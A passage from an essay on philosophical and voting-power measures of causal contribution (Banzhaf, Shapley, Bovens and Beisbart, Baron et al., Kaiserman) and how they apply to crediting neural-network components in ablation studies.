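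Felsenthal and Machover also show that a voter's share can fall when it gains votes. Seven shareholders with 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes unanimously approve a proposal that needs 11. The largest has a share of 11/23, or 47.8 per cent. If it first buys one of the single votes, it casts seven votes for the proposal instead of six, but its share falls to 17/36, or 47.2 per cent. Its γ is 1 in both cases, because the proposal cannot pass without it.

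They add that if the shareholders were firms dumping a toxin, the worst polluter could reduce its share of a fixed fine by taking over a smaller one. The 2009 paper's rule of counting equal units avoids this for toxins, because under it the worst polluter's share would rise from 6/16 to 7/16. But these are the firms' shares of the toxin, so for a single threshold the rule makes the index unnecessary.

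Felsenthal and Machover accept that someone who has to divide a fixed reward or penalty needs shares. They attribute the odd results to that task, because more than one voter can be critical in the same case, and the total number of cases with a critical voter varies with the voting rule.

### Votes that influence other votes

Holding every working component at its recorded output would give no credit to a component that affects the output only through later components. Bovens and Beisbart studied a similar problem in voting, where one member's vote can change another's.

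*Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2008) gives the example of a court of three judges that decides by majority. Each judge votes yes half of the time. Thomas votes the same way as Scalia 90 per cent of the time, and Ginsburg votes independently. The judges' influence depends on why Scalia and Thomas agree.

| Reason for the agreement | Scalia | Thomas | Ginsburg |
|---|---|---|---|
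| Thomas follows Scalia | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| They share political views | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The figure of 0.9 is how much changing Scalia's vote from no to yes raises the probability that the proposal passes. If Scalia votes no, the proposal passes only if both of the others vote yes, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If Scalia had voted yes instead, Thomas would probably have followed, and the proposal would have failed only if both of the others had voted no. That also has probability 0.05, so the proposal would have passed with probability 0.95. If Scalia and Thomas merely share views, changing Scalia's vote doesn't change Thomas's, and Scalia's influence is only 0.5.

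When votes are independent and yes and no are equally likely, this measure equals the raw Banzhaf value, which is 0.5 for each judge. It can be negative. If the other two judges always voted against Scalia, his yes vote would defeat the proposal, and his influence would be −1.

*How to make a difference* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2009) later proposed another measure of a member's power: the probability that the outcome would have been different if the member had voted differently. It is never negative, and it also works for a single occasion. Suppose A, B and C decide by majority, B always copies A, and all three vote no. If A had voted yes, B would have followed, and the proposal would have passed. A therefore has a power of 1, while B and C have none. For a member who influences no other vote, the measure equals the probability of being critical. The 2009 draft proposes using it to measure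 responsibility but does not work out how.

Ordinary ablation already includes this kind of influence. Suppose a unit fires when at least two of its inputs A, B and C are on, and B copies A, so ablating A also turns off B. The unit then fires only for coalitions that contain A and at least one of B and C, just like the earlier unit with weights 2, 1 and 1. The raw Banzhaf values are therefore 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, although the unit gives all three the same weight. If the experimenter instead held B at its recorded output whenever B was not ablated, each input would have a value of 1/2.

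Letting later components respond gives A credit for its effect on B, but it also gives credit to dormant backups. Holding later components fixed removes both kinds of credit. A study of one output could report the scores from both methods, because a large difference would show that much of a component's credit depends on how other components react.

### Whether contribution comes in amounts

All of these measures assume that one thing can contribute more than another to a single event. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue against this assumption in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, criticising Braham and van Hees among others. Baron and colleagues imagine that one of the paper's authors had the main idea, another put in the most hours, and a third wrote most of the words. We can compare their ideas, hours or words, but Baron and colleagues argue that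 there is no further fact about who contributed more to causing the paper.

They first argue that we don't need degrees of causation. Any theory of them has to explain why one thing is more of a cause than another, perhaps because it was closer to being necessary, and we can use that explanation directly. If one director's negligence cost a bankrupt company a million dollars and another's cost it a hundred thousand, a court can hold the first more liable for causing a larger loss, without deciding who was "more of a cause" of the bankruptcy.

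Their second argument is that no single measure deserves to be called the degree of causation. In the five-input unit, each input is sufficient but not necessary when one is enough, and necessary but not sufficient when all five are needed, so it is hard to say in which case an input contributes more. The raw Banzhaf value is 1/16 in both cases, while γ is about 30 times higher when all five are needed.

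Carolina Sartorio had earlier used a similar pair of cases, involving shooters, to argue that degrees of causation are an illusion. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that a conflict between measures does not show that there is nothing to measure. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, yet few people conclude that rightness is an illusion. He also argues against giving up degrees of causation because historians, doctors and courts rely on them. Baron and colleagues accept that these practices are reasonable, but think the underlying quantities can support the practices directly.

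Another reply is to accept several kinds of degree, each useful for a different purpose. Baron and colleagues object that this leaves unclear why they should all count as degrees of causation. The dispute is partly about terminology, and it matters little to an experimenter who states which quantity a score measures.

Baron and colleagues use Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue against combining the different measures into an overall ranking. According to the theorem, no method of combining several rankings into one can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous agreement, compare two items without reference to a third, and also avoid always following the same ranking.

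Arrow's theorem is a weaker objection for networks. It applies when we know only the order of the items on each scale, or cannot compare the scales. A component's average effects at different coalition sizes are all in the same unit, such as points of accuracy, so we can average them. The Shapley value does this with equal weights and meets all four conditions. But we cannot use the theorem to choose the weights, and the second argument still applies to that choice.

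Baron and colleagues limit their scepticism to single events. They find it plausible that one kind of cause can be stronger than another in a population, for example that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. Their arguments therefore do not apply to a component's average effect over many prompts, but they do count against statements such as "this head was responsible for 30 per cent of the answer". It would be safer to say that the head's Shapley value was 30 per cent of the difference in margin between the intact and fully ablated networks.

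### Whether the credit should have a fixed total

Kaiserman argues in *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021) that it is a mistake to treat responsibility for an outcome as a fixed amount to divide among those responsible. In his view, how responsible someone is depends on that person's own relation to the outcome, not on how responsible anyone else is. Braham and van Hees agree that responsibility need not have a fixed total. They require a fixed total only for causal contribution, so that they can compare people's shares.

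A fixed total makes sense when there is a fixed quantity to divide. If an answer's margin is 2.5 in the intact network and 0 in the fully ablated one, a researcher may want to divide those 2.5 units among the components, as Shapley values do. If the researcher instead wants to know how easily the output could have been lost, the scores need not add up to any particular total. For example, five inputs that are all needed can each have a γ of 1.

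Raw Banzhaf values have no fixed total, but they depend on which other components are present. A component that can produce the output alone has a value of 1. Adding one duplicate lowers its value to 1/2, and adding two lowers it to 1/4, because the component is critical only when every duplicate is off. The corresponding Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/3. Someone who thinks a duplicate should not reduce a component's credit for an output would have to reject both indices, and could instead use the effect the component has when it acts alone.

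Braham and van Hees give a different reason for avoiding the Shapley value. They object to its additivity axiom because combining two games creates a new set of causal relations, so there is no reason to expect the old scores to add up. This objection is weak when an experimenter adds up measurements from the same network, such as its margins on two prompts, because the network's causal relations don't change. It would also apply to the raw Banzhaf value, which satisfies the same axiom.

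The choice between the two indices therefore depends mainly on whether the researcher needs to divide a measured quantity, a task that suits Shapley values. For describing how much an output depended on each component, raw Banzhaf values at a stated keep rate are more informative than normalised ones, which discard the total.
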